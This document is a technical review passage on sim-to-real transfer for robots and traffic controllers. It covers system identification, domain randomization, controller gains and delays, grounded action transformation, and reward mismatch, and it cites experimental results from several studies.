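System identification reduces the uncertainty itself by measuring the target. The Shanghai monograph writes it as Bayesian inference:

p(ξ | D) ∝ p(D | ξ) × p(ξ)

Here D is a set of recorded trajectories, p(D | ξ) measures how well a simulator with parameters ξ reproduces them, and p(ξ) represents what the engineers knew about the parameters beforehand, for example from data sheets. A single best estimate of ξ is often enough, but the full distribution on the left also shows how uncertain the parameters remain after the measurements, so it is a natural source for randomization ranges.

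The recordings have to include motion that depends on the mechanism being modelled. A grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction, and different combinations of motor strength, payload and controller gain can produce nearly identical motions. Engineers may therefore need fast reversals to measure a motor's response, or controlled pushes to measure friction. A method called SimOpt adjusts the distribution of parameters until simulated runs of the current policy match real ones, retrains the policy, and then repeats both steps. The simulator may still be inaccurate in situations that none of these policies reached.

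Time on the real robot is limited, so engineers must decide how much of it to spend on measurement and how much uncertainty to handle through randomization. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this choice on a pendulum. A second simulator with hidden parameters stood in for reality, so this was a sim-to-sim test. The pendulum in that simulator had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both.

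Rizvi and Tomar estimated the pendulum's mass and length from noisy readings, using 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 rollouts (recorded runs with random torques). They then trained a policy with no randomization, or with mass and length drawn from a band of 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent on either side of the estimate. They repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 250 runs, and scored each policy on the hidden pendulum without further training. Returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better.

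| Preparation | Mean return on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
| No measurement, train at the initial guess | −771 |
| No measurement, 50 percent band around the guess | −764 |
| No measurement, entire plausible range | −749 |
| 5 rollouts, no randomization | about −420 |
| 10 rollouts, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 rollouts, no randomization | −337 |

Ten rollouts closed almost the whole gap. Once Rizvi and Tomar had any measurements, the best width for the range of simulated conditions was zero. Even a 20 percent band lowered the return by 18 to 35 points, and a 50 percent band lowered it by 165 to 198.

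The most informative result for domain randomization is that training on the entire plausible range was no better, by any statistically clear margin, than training on the 50 percent band around the initial guess. The 50 percent band may have failed because it stops at a mass of 1.5, below the true value of 2.0. But the plausible range runs from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters and does include the true pendulum. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a single policy trained for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each one. They used standard soft actor-critic, which has no memory with which to identify the pendulum. Policies trained on the widest bands may also have needed more than the 75,000 training steps they got.

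The parameter estimates remained rough. After 50 rollouts, their average distance from the true values was 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Returns had stopped improving long before that, so the policy evidently didn't need a simulation that matched the pendulum exactly.

The benefit of measurement depends on how accurate the first guess is. When Rizvi and Tomar moved the hidden pendulum closer to the guess, measuring improved the return by only 29 points. When they moved it further away, randomization helped somewhat in the runs without measurements. With twice the sensor noise, the estimates needed about 50 rollouts to settle.

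The experiment's design also favours measurement. Only two parameters are unknown, and both simulators use the same equations, so estimating those parameters correctly would make the simulators identical. Rizvi and Tomar recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomizing what remains uncertain. They do not extend the result to cases where the simulator's equations are wrong.

### Intermediate ranges and cautious gaits

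The equations do differ in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which compares walking policies trained with narrow, intermediate and wide randomization ranges. The policies were trained for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. The table gives some of the ranges and the error in following a commanded forward speed. Masses are multiples of the nominal value.

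| Range | Link masses | Control delay | Forward tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | up to 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | up to 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | up to 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The comparison seems to be between two simulators, without hardware, because the error for the reference range matches the paper's result for policies trained in Isaac Gym and tested in MuJoCo. The narrow range did worst, unlike on the pendulum, where no randomization was best. This is probably because no choice of masses and delays makes one physics engine behave exactly like the other, so some variation in training is useful even around good estimates. Cha and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy at wider ranges to conservative behaviour. The range barely affected sideways and turning speeds, so one policy's sensitivity to the range can differ by direction.

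Moderate caution can be useful. Jenelten and colleagues trained their two-wheeled robot to ride through a slalom, jump a 1.2-metre gap from a ramp and land on a staircase. It succeeded in 99 percent of simulated runs and in 8 of 10 real ones. During development, the real robot failed in ways that never occurred in simulation. It slipped off the ramp when it took the turn too fast, and when it jumped too fast, it flew over the stairs and landed too hard on flat ground. When it jumped too slowly, its rear wheel struck the edge of the stairs. This worked in simulation but burst tyres and broke rims on the real robot.

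In all these cases, the robot had the right plan but carried out part of it at the wrong speed. Jenelten and colleagues spent months adjusting the randomization and the track to make the policy conservative enough to avoid these failures but aggressive enough to finish the course. Settings from an earlier jumping task failed on this one because they were slightly too conservative. Widening the range of simulated conditions would not necessarily have helped, because the policy could also fail by being too slow.

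Randomization doesn't always lower performance in simulation. Jenelten and colleagues found that policies trained with and without it scored roughly the same there, and that those trained without it were slightly slower on average, contrary to the simple expectation that randomization slows a policy. Their simulated scores therefore could not show whether randomization helped on the real robot.

### Errors outside the simulator's equations

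Wide ranges should be most valuable when the simulator omits something that matters, such as play in the gears or a floor that gives way. Estimating masses accurately cannot correct for the omission, but training under varied conditions might still help if one of the simulated variations has a similar effect on the robot.

Cha and colleagues show why widening the range of simulated conditions may fail. Changing a robot's mass or friction in a simulator has the same effect as adding torque at each joint that depends on how the robot is moving. The simulator's equations limit which patterns of added torque can arise this way, so wider ranges will not reproduce a real effect that fits none of these patterns.

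They instead add the torques directly. At the start of each training episode, they draw random weights for a small neural network, which turns the robot's current state into extra torques of up to 50 newton-metres. This exposes the policy to a new, arbitrary error in the physics each time; the network is never trained to imitate the real robot. Half of the simulated robots train without these disturbances so that the policy also learns to walk normally.

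They compared policies trained with neural-network torques, with ordinary parameter randomization, and with simpler random forces. In one test they added springs to the simulated joints, which none of the policies had encountered, and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. The policies trained with parameter randomization stopped making progress, while those trained with random forces averaged 0.06 m/s and those trained with neural-network torques averaged 0.36 m/s. Part of this difference existed before they added the springs, when the policies trained with parameter randomization averaged 0.42 m/s and those trained with neural-network torques averaged 0.83 m/s.

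Results on the real robot were similar. All three methods transferred to an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat, with heavier feet and extra batteries on the robot, every policy trained with parameter randomization fell. Some of those trained with random forces got across, as did all of those trained with neural-network torques. The training framework gives the policy a recurrent network that summarizes recent observations, so memory alone was not enough to handle a kind of floor that the simulator never produced.

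These results support adding variety to training, which is different from widening the ranges of the same parameters. Rizvi and Tomar cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which simple random forces were competitive with online adaptation when the simulator's model was wrong.

Engineers can also use real data to correct the simulator's equations. The Shanghai monograph describes ASAP, a method that records a humanoid running a simulator-trained policy, then trains a network to adjust each action in the simulator until the simulated motion matches the recording. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator. In the method's own evaluation, the resulting policies followed agile motions more accurately than those produced with system identification or domain randomization. A learned correction may fit the recordings for the wrong reason, such as compensating for a badly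 measured motor, so it needs testing at speeds and loads outside the recordings.

### Randomizing what the robot can see

The clearest benefits on real hardware appear in a study that randomized the camera position, table height, background, lighting and presence of irrelevant objects, but not the physics. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on 100 simulated demonstrations per task. They tested it on a real two-armed robot in more than 10,000 trials across the whole study.

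| Task | Real success without randomization | With all factors randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 2.7% | 49.7% |
| Place an empty cup | 5.4% | 41.0% |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Stack two bowls | 26.2% | 63.1% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.5% | 23.8% |

Average success rose from 7 to 38 percent. Randomizing table height and camera position helped most. On the bell task, randomizing only the table height raised success to 36.9 percent, while randomizing only the lighting raised it to 12.3 percent.

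This result differs from the pendulum result because the two studies randomized different kinds of things. A pendulum policy without memory cannot infer the pendulum's mass, so it has to compromise between the possible masses. A policy with a camera receives images that show the table's height. Training on many heights teaches it to adjust its movement to the height in the image, instead of repeating a motion that works at one height. Jin and colleagues similarly suggest that spatial variation strengthens the link between a model's visual input and its movements. The correct movement does not depend on background or lighting, so the policy can learn to ignore them, again without compromise. Randomizing table height, background or lighting therefore improves the policy's strategy, while randomizing a hidden mass mostly changes its settings.

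Jin and colleagues also compared drawing a new scene once per episode with changing it in every frame. Changing the camera position in every frame raised real-world success by a further 3 to 8 percentage points, even though real cameras don't move that way. Matching the real timescale matters less here, perhaps because this model acts on the current image and has no history from which to infer the camera's position.

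Randomization helped with reinforcement learning as well as with demonstrations. In a related version of the model, reinforcement learning in an unrandomized simulator raised average real success from 5.6 to 33.4 percent, and adding randomization raised it to 42.8 percent. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone. More realistic images also helped. More realistic physics helped less, perhaps partly because of the choice of tasks.

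### Training on simulated and real data together

Engineers often use simulated and real data in the same training run for robots that rely on cameras to handle objects. This method, called co-training, minimizes a weighted sum of the errors on the two sources. In one study cited in the Shanghai monograph, adding simulated data improved real performance by an average of 38 percent across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. The benefit persisted when the researchers increased the real data to 400 demonstrations.

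A second study used a simpler task, in which a robot pushed an object across a flat surface. When real data were scarce, adding simulated data raised the success rate two- to sevenfold, but the gains levelled off unless real data were added too. Accurate physics mattered more than realistic images, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues found. Training on simulated and real data together also worked better than training in simulation first and then fine-tuning on real data, at least on this task.

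The best policies in the pushing study could tell simulated inputs from real ones, and a modest visual difference between the two improved performance. This is surprising if sim-to-real training aims to make the two look identical to the policy. According to a later analysis, also described in the monograph, the policy has to represent simulated and real scenes similarly enough to share what it learns between them, but differently enough to apply the right dynamics to each.

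The gripping example shows why it helps to keep simulated and real data distinct. Suppose half the training items are simulated and need a force of 1.5, and the other half are real and need 1.0. If slipping is still nine times as bad as squeezing too hard, a robot that cannot tell the two kinds apart should use 1.5 on everything. If it can tell them apart, it should use 1.0 on real items, and it can still learn from the simulated ones where to place its fingers.

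## Action scale, controller gains and delays

A policy's output usually passes through several layers of software and hardware before the robot moves. Each layer has its own parameters, such as a scale, a stiffness or a delay. If these differ between the simulator and the real robot, the same output produces a different motion.

### From output to motion

A typical policy for a robot arm outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint, perhaps 50 times a second. Software multiplies this number by an *action scale* and adds it to a reference angle, often the joint's current one, to get a target angle. A low-level controller then drives the motor towards the target. A common choice is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes the torque

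τ = Kp·(q_target − q) − Kd·q̇

where q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. The controller behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target and a damper that resists movement. The two *gains*, Kp and Kd, set the stiffness of the spring and the strength of the damper.

Suppose the policy outputs 0.5 for a joint at rest. The table shows what happens under different settings.

| Action scale | Stiffness Kp | Torque limit | Distance to target | Starting torque |
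|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 rad | 100 Nm/rad | none | 0.1 rad | 10 Nm |
| 0.4 rad | 100 Nm/rad | none | 0.2 rad | 20 Nm |
| 0.2 rad | 200 Nm/rad | none | 0.1 rad | 20 Nm |
| 0.2 rad | 400 Nm/rad | 25 Nm | 0.1 rad | 25 Nm |

Doubling the scale and doubling the stiffness have the same effect on the starting torque, but only the scale changes the joint's target position. In the last row, the controller commands 40 Nm, but the motor can deliver only 25 Nm. With these settings, every output above 0.31 produces the same starting torque.

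Delays can turn a good correction into a bad one. Suppose a joint is off target and the policy corrects the whole error at every step. Without a delay, the error is gone after one step. If the policy receives each position one step late, it keeps correcting an error that it has already removed, and the joint swings back and forth indefinitely. Correcting half the error at each step would let the joint settle. The policy has the right strategy in both cases, but the best size of correction depends on the delay. (Traffic-signal controllers also face delays, which the next section covers.)

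### Steering through curvature

For a car at low speed, a simple formula relates the steering angle to the path. If the front wheels are at an angle δ and the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) is L, the path has curvature

κ = tan(δ) / L

A steering command of 0.10 radians on a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase gives a curvature of tan(0.10)/2.9, or about 0.0346 per metre. The same command makes a car with a 2.5-metre wheelbase turn about 16 percent more tightly. To keep the path the same, an engineer can convert the command to a curvature and then to an angle for the new car, which gives arctan(2.5 × 0.0346), or about 0.086 radians.

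The mismatch can be much larger when the policy outputs steering as a fraction of the vehicle's range. In *Sim2Real-AD*, the default simulated car has a wheelbase of 2.875 metres and can turn its wheels by 70 degrees. The real vehicle, an electric Ford van, has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres and a limit of 38.5 degrees. A command of 10 percent of the range would give the simulated car a turning radius of 23 metres and the van one of 55 metres.

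The policy in *Sim2Real-AD* outputs curvature and speed, and a controller turns speed errors into throttle and braking. At deployment, engineers take the wheelbase and steering limit from the vehicle's manual and spend about ten minutes tuning the controller's three gains. The whole setup, including camera measurements, takes about half an hour and requires no further training.

The policy still has to learn to drive through this interface. It trains for a million steps with a perfect overhead map from the simulator, then for another half million with a rougher map computed from a simulated front camera, the same kind of map the van's camera supplies. An earlier attempt to introduce the new actions and the rougher map together made training unstable.

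### The guarantee in Sim2Real-AD

*Sim2Real-AD* also gives a lower bound on the policy's expected return on the real vehicle:

J_real ≥ J_sim − C₁·ε_seg − C₂·ε_pid − C₃·δ / (1 − γ)²

Here ε_seg is the error in labelling the camera image and ε_pid is the error in following the commanded curvature. In the last term, δ is a limit on how much the distribution of the policy's observations differs between the second training phase and the real road. The theorem assumes that all three errors are bounded, and that small changes in the inputs cause only limited changes in the reward and in the policy's actions.

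The second error term grows with the square of speed. A constant curvature error of ε moves a vehicle sideways by about v²T²ε/2 after T seconds at speed v. With an error of 0.005 per metre, the van would drift 17 centimetres in two seconds at 15 km/h, the speed limit in the road tests. At 35 km/h, the highest speed the policy can request, it would drift 95 centimetres.

The last term makes the bound very loose. Training used γ = 0.98, so 1/(1 − γ)² is 2,500, and C₃ is twice the largest possible reward. If rewards run from zero to that maximum, a difference in observations of only 1 percent (δ = 0.01) subtracts 50 times the maximum reward from the bound. No policy could earn more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. The formula is more useful for listing sources of error than for predicting performance.

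It also compares the policy only with its own score in simulation, which the new interface lowered. The table shows the share of test routes that three policies completed successfully in simulation. ChatScene-SAC trained with a hand-designed reward, VLM-RL with one that compares images with short descriptions, and DriveVLM-RL with one that adds a vision-language model's judgements about hazards.

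| Policy | Original interface | Curvature and speed | Curvature, speed and camera-based map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 63% | 20% | 20% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 37% | 20% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 37% | 27% |

The curvature-and-speed interface hurt ChatScene-SAC most, probably because the speed controller could not reproduce its abrupt commands. An interface can prevent manoeuvres that a policy relies on. The original DriveVLM-RL policy, given the camera-based map without adaptation, succeeded in 6 of 30 runs (20 percent), compared with 8 of 30 (27 percent) for the full method.

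On the road, DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at following a car, 16 of 20 at passing a static obstacle, and 15 of 20 at a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby. With the same interface, VLM-RL succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials, respectively. These tests were much easier than the simulated routes, and all were run on one day at low speed, so the higher success rates than in simulation do not mean that the policies drive better in reality.

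In one trial, VLM-RL braked as it approached a parked vehicle but never steered around it. Better steering conversion would not have helped, because the policy had not learned to go around. The trials cannot show how much the conversion contributed, because the original policies' commands could not run on the van. The method also does not help on unfamiliar roads. In four simulated towns that were not part of training, DriveVLM-RL succeeded on at most 10 percent of routes with either interface.

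### Learning the conversion from data

Many robots have no conversion formula as simple as the one for steering. Grounded action transformation, an earlier method, learns the conversion from recordings and applies it inside the simulator. *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning* (Hanna, Desai and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the method.

The method first runs the current policy on the robot and in the simulator. From the real recordings, it trains a forward model f, which predicts what an action a will do in state s. From the simulated recordings, it trains an inverse model, which finds the action that would have a given effect in the simulator. It then replaces every action in the simulator with

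g(s, a) = f_sim⁻¹( s, f(s, a) )

If a 10-degree command moves the real arm by only 4 degrees, the modified simulator replaces that command with one that moves the simulated arm by 4 degrees. A policy trained in this simulator learns to give larger commands, and it then runs on the robot without any conversion. Hanna and colleagues also cite a method by Christiano and colleagues that leaves the simulator unchanged and instead transforms the policy's actions on the real robot.

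In a sim-to-sim test, the small humanoid robot NAO had to raise its arms to 45 degrees. Its joints responded faster in the training simulator than in the one that stood in for reality, so the policy learned weak commands and the arms stopped short. Grounding made the joints in the training simulator respond more slowly and brought the arms closer to the target.

Hanna and colleagues then tuned 15 parameters of an existing walking program for the real NAO. Two rounds of grounding raised its speed by 43 percent, from 19.5 to 28.0 centimetres per second. Each round used 30,000 simulated walks, and the first round needed only 65 real walks, including those used to test the candidates. In a sim-to-sim version of this task, learning without grounding failed to find a stable, faster walk in 7 of 10 attempts, while learning with grounding failed in 1. Adding random noise to the actions instead, a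 simple form of domain randomization, failed in 5.

The correction is reliable only near the behaviour in the recordings. As training continued, the policy moved away from that behaviour and began to exploit errors in the simulator again, so the policies that walked best came from early in training. Hanna and colleagues therefore collected new recordings before the second round.

Randomness causes a different failure, because the forward model predicts only the most likely result of each action. In a small grid world where the agent sometimes moves in a random direction, the policy always took the shortest path, along the edge of a cliff, whereas an accurate model would have led it to take a longer, safer path. This error in the action model changed the strategy as well as the size of the actions. A version of the method that samples from possible results fixed the problem. On a bumpy floor,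 the NAO fell in all 10 trials after two rounds of the original method and in 1 of 10 after two rounds of the sampling version, at about the same speed.

The original method also struggled with larger policy networks. In *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), Karnan, Desai and colleagues found that it could transfer a pendulum policy with one layer of four neurons but not one with two layers of 64. They suspected that the two models' errors were compounding. Their version trains a single network to output the change in each action, and rewards it for making the simulator's next state match the forward model's prediction. When the "real" pendulum was heavier than the simulated one, the network learned to shrink the actions, since a weaker push on a light pendulum has the same effect as a stronger push on a heavy one. With this version, larger policies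 transferred in three sim-to-sim tasks. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) extends the original idea to traffic signals.

### Stiff controllers and oscillation

Engineers usually choose a controller's gains to suit the task, with low stiffness for contact and high stiffness for precision. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, argue that this makes less sense when a learned policy supplies the targets, because the policy can compensate for the gains. They trained one policy with soft joints to hold its position firmly, and another with joints 32 times stiffer to give way when pushed. In practice, the first was about five times stiffer than the second. A policy with soft joints can resist a push by setting a target further from the current position.

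Bronars and colleagues could also train successful policies by reinforcement learning with either soft or stiff controllers, as long as they retuned settings such as the action scale. Engineers still can't freely change the gains after training, because a policy that has learned to output distant targets for soft joints will push too hard if the joints are made stiffer.

Researchers tested transfer on a real Franka arm with 49 combinations of stiffness and damping. For each combination, they moved the arm's joints back and forth for four seconds and fitted the simulator's stiffness, damping, friction and motor inertia to the recording. They then trained policies in the fitted simulators to reach target positions and ran them unchanged on the arm. The error score is the sum of squared differences in joint position and velocity between a real run and a simulated run from the same start, averaged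 over 30 real runs for each combination.

| Reaching task | Error with stiff, overdamped gains | Error with all other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Joint angles, with domain randomization | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| Hand position and orientation | 0.198 | 0.123 |

An overdamped controller has enough damping for the joint to approach its target without overshooting. The simulators for stiff, overdamped controllers fitted their recordings best, with less than a tenth of the error of the others. These controllers mask the effects of friction and flexibility in the joints, so the arm follows a smooth command closely both in simulation and in reality. But when a policy chose the commands, the arm often vibrated rapidly, which put the policy in states it had not encountered in training.

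Bronars and colleagues suggest that the policy reacts to a small disturbance, the stiff controller follows that reaction with a large torque, and the movement creates a new disturbance. Slowing the policy from 100 actions a second to 10 gives the joints time to settle between commands. Across all the gains, this reduced the share of runs with vibration from 21.8 percent to 5.0 percent, which supports the explanation. The vibration may also arise partly because the simulator updated its physics 100 times a second while the real controller ran 1,000 times a second. This difference could matter more for stiff joints, but the experiment did not test it separately.

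High damping was not harmful in general. For policies that imitate demonstrations, soft and overdamped gains worked best, with 85 percent success at stacking blocks against 39 percent for other gains. Bronars and colleagues explain this with a formula for a single joint. If the policy's errors are random and independent with variance σ², the joint's position has variance

σ²·Kp / (2·Kd)

so more damping means less disturbance. In the transfer experiment, however, more damping went with larger errors. The formula probably doesn't apply there because a policy that reacts to its own vibration makes errors that are not independent.

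### Contact and saturation

A thin interface works when the quantities it passes on determine the outcome and the machine can deliver them. For example, curvature and speed largely determine a van's path on a quiet road at 15 km/h. A target position is enough for an arm moving through empty space, as in the transfer tests by Bronars and colleagues, as long as the controller doesn't cause vibrations.

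Contact breaks this link, because an object can stop the arm before it reaches the target. Suppose the warehouse robot pulls a stuck bag towards a point 2 centimetres beyond where the bag will move, and the bag tears at 10 newtons. With a stiffness of 450 newtons per metre, the robot pulls with 9 newtons and the bag holds. With a stiffness of 550, it pulls with 11 newtons and the bag tears. If the item is loose, both controllers bring it to the same place, so a test without contact would not reveal the difference.

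For tasks with contact, engineers therefore need to match the controllers themselves. Han and Deng (2026), in *DAPPT*, did this for a robotic arm and hand that learned to use tools such as a sand scoop and a rolling pin. They chose low stiffness so that the tools would give way on contact, then adjusted the simulated damping until the same commands moved the simulated and real arms along similar paths. During training, they also varied the stiffness by ±30 percent and the damping by ±20 percent. The real arm still drifted because its controller did not fully compensate for the 1.3-kilogram hand's weight. They left the controller unchanged and trained the policy with a constant, randomly chosen force of up to 1.4 newtons on the end of the arm. Han and Deng call the damping adjustment "quite important", but their ablation tests covered other parts of the method, so how much it contributed is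 unknown.

Across six tasks, the real robot made the right movement in 108 of 120 trials and achieved the intended result in 87. The difference is clearest in scooping, which the policy learned without any simulated sand. The robot made the right movement in all 20 scooping trials but got an adequate scoop in only 14.

Saturation is harder to correct, because several outputs lead to the same motion and no conversion can separate them. The simulated car in *Sim2Real-AD* can follow a path with a curvature of up to 0.96 per metre, but the van can follow only 0.22. With the simulated car's scaling, every steering output above about 23 percent of the policy's range turns the van's wheels as far as they go. This made little difference on the nearly straight test roads but would matter in a car park. The 15 km/h speed limit has a similar effect. On recorded images from the stop-sign test, the policy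 requested an average of 32.4 km/h when the road was clear and 30.0 km/h when it detected a hazard, and the limit reduces both to 15 km/h. The recordings are only a rough guide, since the policy slowed down and stopped in most of the live trials.

Even with a well-matched controller, the best speed or angle for a tool may depend on material that the simulator leaves out. Han and Deng made these settings inputs to the policy so that engineers could choose them after training. For scooping, the inputs are the scoop's angle, its distance through the sand, and the speeds of insertion and lifting. They found good values by searching in a second simulator that included sand. With the same network, the real robot scooped an average of 2.9 grams when every input was at the middle of its range, and 7.7 grams in its successful trials with the values from the search.

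## When the simulated reward differs from the real objective

A controller can carry out its commands exactly and still do badly, because training rewarded something other than what its owners want. Designers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of costs:

R = −( w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … )

Each φ is a penalized quantity, such as delay or fuel use, and each w is its weight. Only the ratios between the weights matter.

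### How a wrong weight flips a choice

Suppose a traffic-signal controller must choose between two plans. Plan A causes 10 minutes of delay and 4 stops, and plan B causes 12 minutes of delay and 1 stop. If each minute of delay has a weight of 1 and each stop has a weight of w, the total penalty is 10 + 4w for plan A and 12 + w for plan B. Plan B has the lower penalty when w is above 2/3, the weight at which avoiding three stops exactly offsets two extra minutes of delay.

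If the designers train with w = 0.5, the controller picks plan A. If the city's true weight is 2, plan A costs 18 and plan B costs 14, so the regret is 4. If the true weight is 0.7, the regret is only 0.1. Training with w = 100 would give no regret in either case, because the controller would pick plan B. The regret depends on whether the training weight and the true weight lie on opposite sides of the switching point, and on how far the true weight is from it. A real controller chooses among many plans and has many switching points, so a wrong weight is more likely to fall on the wrong side of one.

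The controller in this example predicts both delay and stops perfectly. Its only error is in how it weighs one against the other, which is part of its policy calibration.

### Costs the simulator cannot compute

A missing penalty is harder to correct than one with the wrong weight. The traffic simulator CityFlow doesn't model exhaust emissions, so a controller trained in it isn't penalized for them. The designers can still influence emissions by penalizing quantities that rise and fall with them. If most of the extra exhaust comes from cars that stop and start again, a higher penalty on stops will reduce it.

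This doesn't always work. Suppose two plans cause the same delay and the same number of stops, but one causes more near-collisions. No weights on delay and stops can make the controller prefer the safer plan. (Simulated users who rate an assistant more favourably than real people would are a related problem, covered in a later section.)

### Four gaps, one at a time

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee et al., 2026) measures how much a wrong reward harms traffic-signal controllers and compares this with the harm from three other kinds of error. In its large sim-to-sim test, controllers train in CityFlow, and another simulator, SUMO, stands in for reality. The test uses ten road networks with 1 to 16 signals, drawn from Tempe and Bullhead City in the United States, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China.

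They first adjusted the vehicle parameters until the same controller produced similar travel times in both simulators, with differences of 0.3 to 19 seconds. They then changed one part of SUMO at a time.

| Gap | What differs in SUMO | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy readings, dead lane detectors, a short detection range, or all three | 16 |
| Action | Signals that respond 20 to 60 seconds late, or rules that forbid some signal changes | 9 |
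| Transition | Cars that accelerate, brake and follow each other as if heavily loaded or in bad weather | 4 |
| Reward | An objective with different weights and, in two settings, a cost that CityFlow cannot compute | 4 |

The two controllers were DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, and PressLight, which builds on a rule that compares the queues before and after a junction. Al Rafi and colleagues compared direct transfer with 18 methods for reducing the gaps, and applied each method only to the gaps it suits. Every method started from the same pretrained controller and could use up to 300 more hours of simulated traffic, at most 100 of them in SUMO.

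For the first three gaps, the score is the average travel time in SUMO minus the average in CityFlow. The SUMO average for each method is the mean of its five best evaluations, while the one for direct transfer comes from a single evaluation. This favours the methods, so the cases where they did worse than direct transfer are more convincing than those where they did slightly better. All runs also used the same random seed.

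### Which gaps hurt and which can be repaired

Performance fell under all four gaps. The table shows average travel times in seconds for DQN at single junctions. The first five rows are severe cases and the last is a mild one. "Best method" is the method that proved best in hindsight, and "fixed timing" is a controller that changes the signals every 30 seconds regardless of traffic.

| Junction and gap | In CityFlow | Direct transfer | Best method | Fixed timing |
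|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullhead City, signals respond 20 s late | 118 | 2,171 | 139 | not tested |
| Bullhead City, detection range of 100 m | 118 | 2,333 | 127 | 183 |
| Bullhead City, rain | 118 | 2,147 | 131 | 208 |
| Tempe, snow | 143 | 1,179 | 214 | 221 |
| Tempe, some signal changes forbidden | 143 | 1,007 | 160 | 888 |
| Ingolstadt, very noisy readings | 30 | 42 | 50 | 54 |

In the rain at Bullhead City, the transferred controller let 95 vehicles through in an hour, compared with about 1,300 after retraining with any of the methods. As in the stopping example, a policy with access to good information did far worse than one that ignored it.

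Late signals caused the largest median gap, and the methods also closed that gap best. The controllers make a decision every 10 seconds, so with a 20-second delay, two earlier decisions are still pending at each new one. Delayed-Q uses a learned model to predict the traffic after the pending decisions take effect, then chooses an action for that predicted state. PRLight makes a similar prediction in one step. At the Tempe junction, a 20-second delay added 373 seconds to travel times under direct transfer, 24 with Delayed-Q and 32 with PRLight. Travel times still rose by 366 seconds with a controller that trained with the delay but acted on the current observation. Both prediction methods assumed a 20-second delay, but they still helped when the delay was 60 seconds, which added 109 seconds with Delayed-Q and 102 with PRLight, compared with 607.

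Forbidden signal changes usually did much less harm, and the methods repaired most of it. When a controller requests a forbidden change, SUMO ignores the request and keeps the current signal. A simple addition called a shield instead substitutes the highest-ranked action that the rules allow, and it generally improved the results further. Because the shield relies on the controller's ranking of actions, applying it to the original controller would have been a good test of whether the control structure survived the transfer, but Al Rafi and colleagues applied it only to controllers they had trained further.

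The severity of a gap doesn't predict how much of it a method can recover. Dead detectors caused the smallest median loss among the observation settings, yet even the best method often did worse there than direct transfer. Congestion also mattered. Losses and recoveries were both largest at Bullhead City, while at the uncongested Ingolstadt junction there was little to recover and the methods often made performance worse.

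Al Rafi and colleagues conclude that the most effective methods tend to estimate what has changed instead of making the policy insensitive to it. The delay results are the best evidence. On the observation gap, a network that reconstructs the true readings from the corrupted ones had a lower median loss than four methods that learn a representation meant to be unaffected by the corruption.

The pattern has several exceptions. Estimating the new driving parameters worked about as well on the transition gap as domain randomization, which estimates nothing. The original version of grounded action transformation, another estimation method, recovered almost nothing on that gap. Shielded domain randomization did best under forbidden signal changes. With the noisiest readings at Bullhead City, domain randomization lost 15 seconds and reconstruction lost 40. Estimation may suit delay because the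 pending decisions are already known and the controller has to predict only their effects.

### Measuring a reward gap

For the reward gap, the scores in the two simulators measure different things. If the designers weight stops at 1 and the city weights them at 2, plan B costs 13 in the simulator and 14 in reality, although it is the best plan in both. When the real objective includes emissions, CityFlow cannot compute the first score at all. Al Rafi and colleagues therefore report the regret:

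regret(π) = R_oracle − R_π

Both terms are returns on the real objective in SUMO. The oracle is a controller trained there for 200 simulated hours with the true reward, which no other method could train on. The four objectives have the following weights.

| Objective | Queue | Delay | Waiting | CO₂ | Unfairness | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | | | |
| Emissions | 0.5 | | | 2 | | |
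| Fairness | 0.5 | | 1 | | 2 | |
| Safety | 0.5 | | | | | 2 |

Unfairness is the largest difference in the number of vehicles served between any two approaches with waiting cars. A near-collision occurs when a car would hit the one in front within 1.5 seconds if neither changed speed. CityFlow can compute all the measures except emissions and near-collisions.

Regret values aren't comparable across networks because the objective is a sum over all junctions, so it grows with the number of junctions and the amount of traffic. On the fairness objective, direct transfer with DQN had a regret of 8.4 at the single junction in Bullhead City and 16.2 on the Tempe network of 16 signals. This difference doesn't mean the controller transferred worse in Tempe. Regret can still rank methods on the same network and objective, but physical quantities such as kilograms of CO₂ are better for comparing networks.

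### Inferring the weights

No existing method addressed the reward gap, so Al Rafi and colleagues built three methods that do. Each learns about the real objective only from the total return of a simulated hour in SUMO.

*Reward inference* first trains several short probe policies, each on a single cost, and runs them in SUMO. It then looks for the weights that best explain the returns, using ridge regression, which minimizes

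Σₖ ( Rₖ + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢₖ )² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

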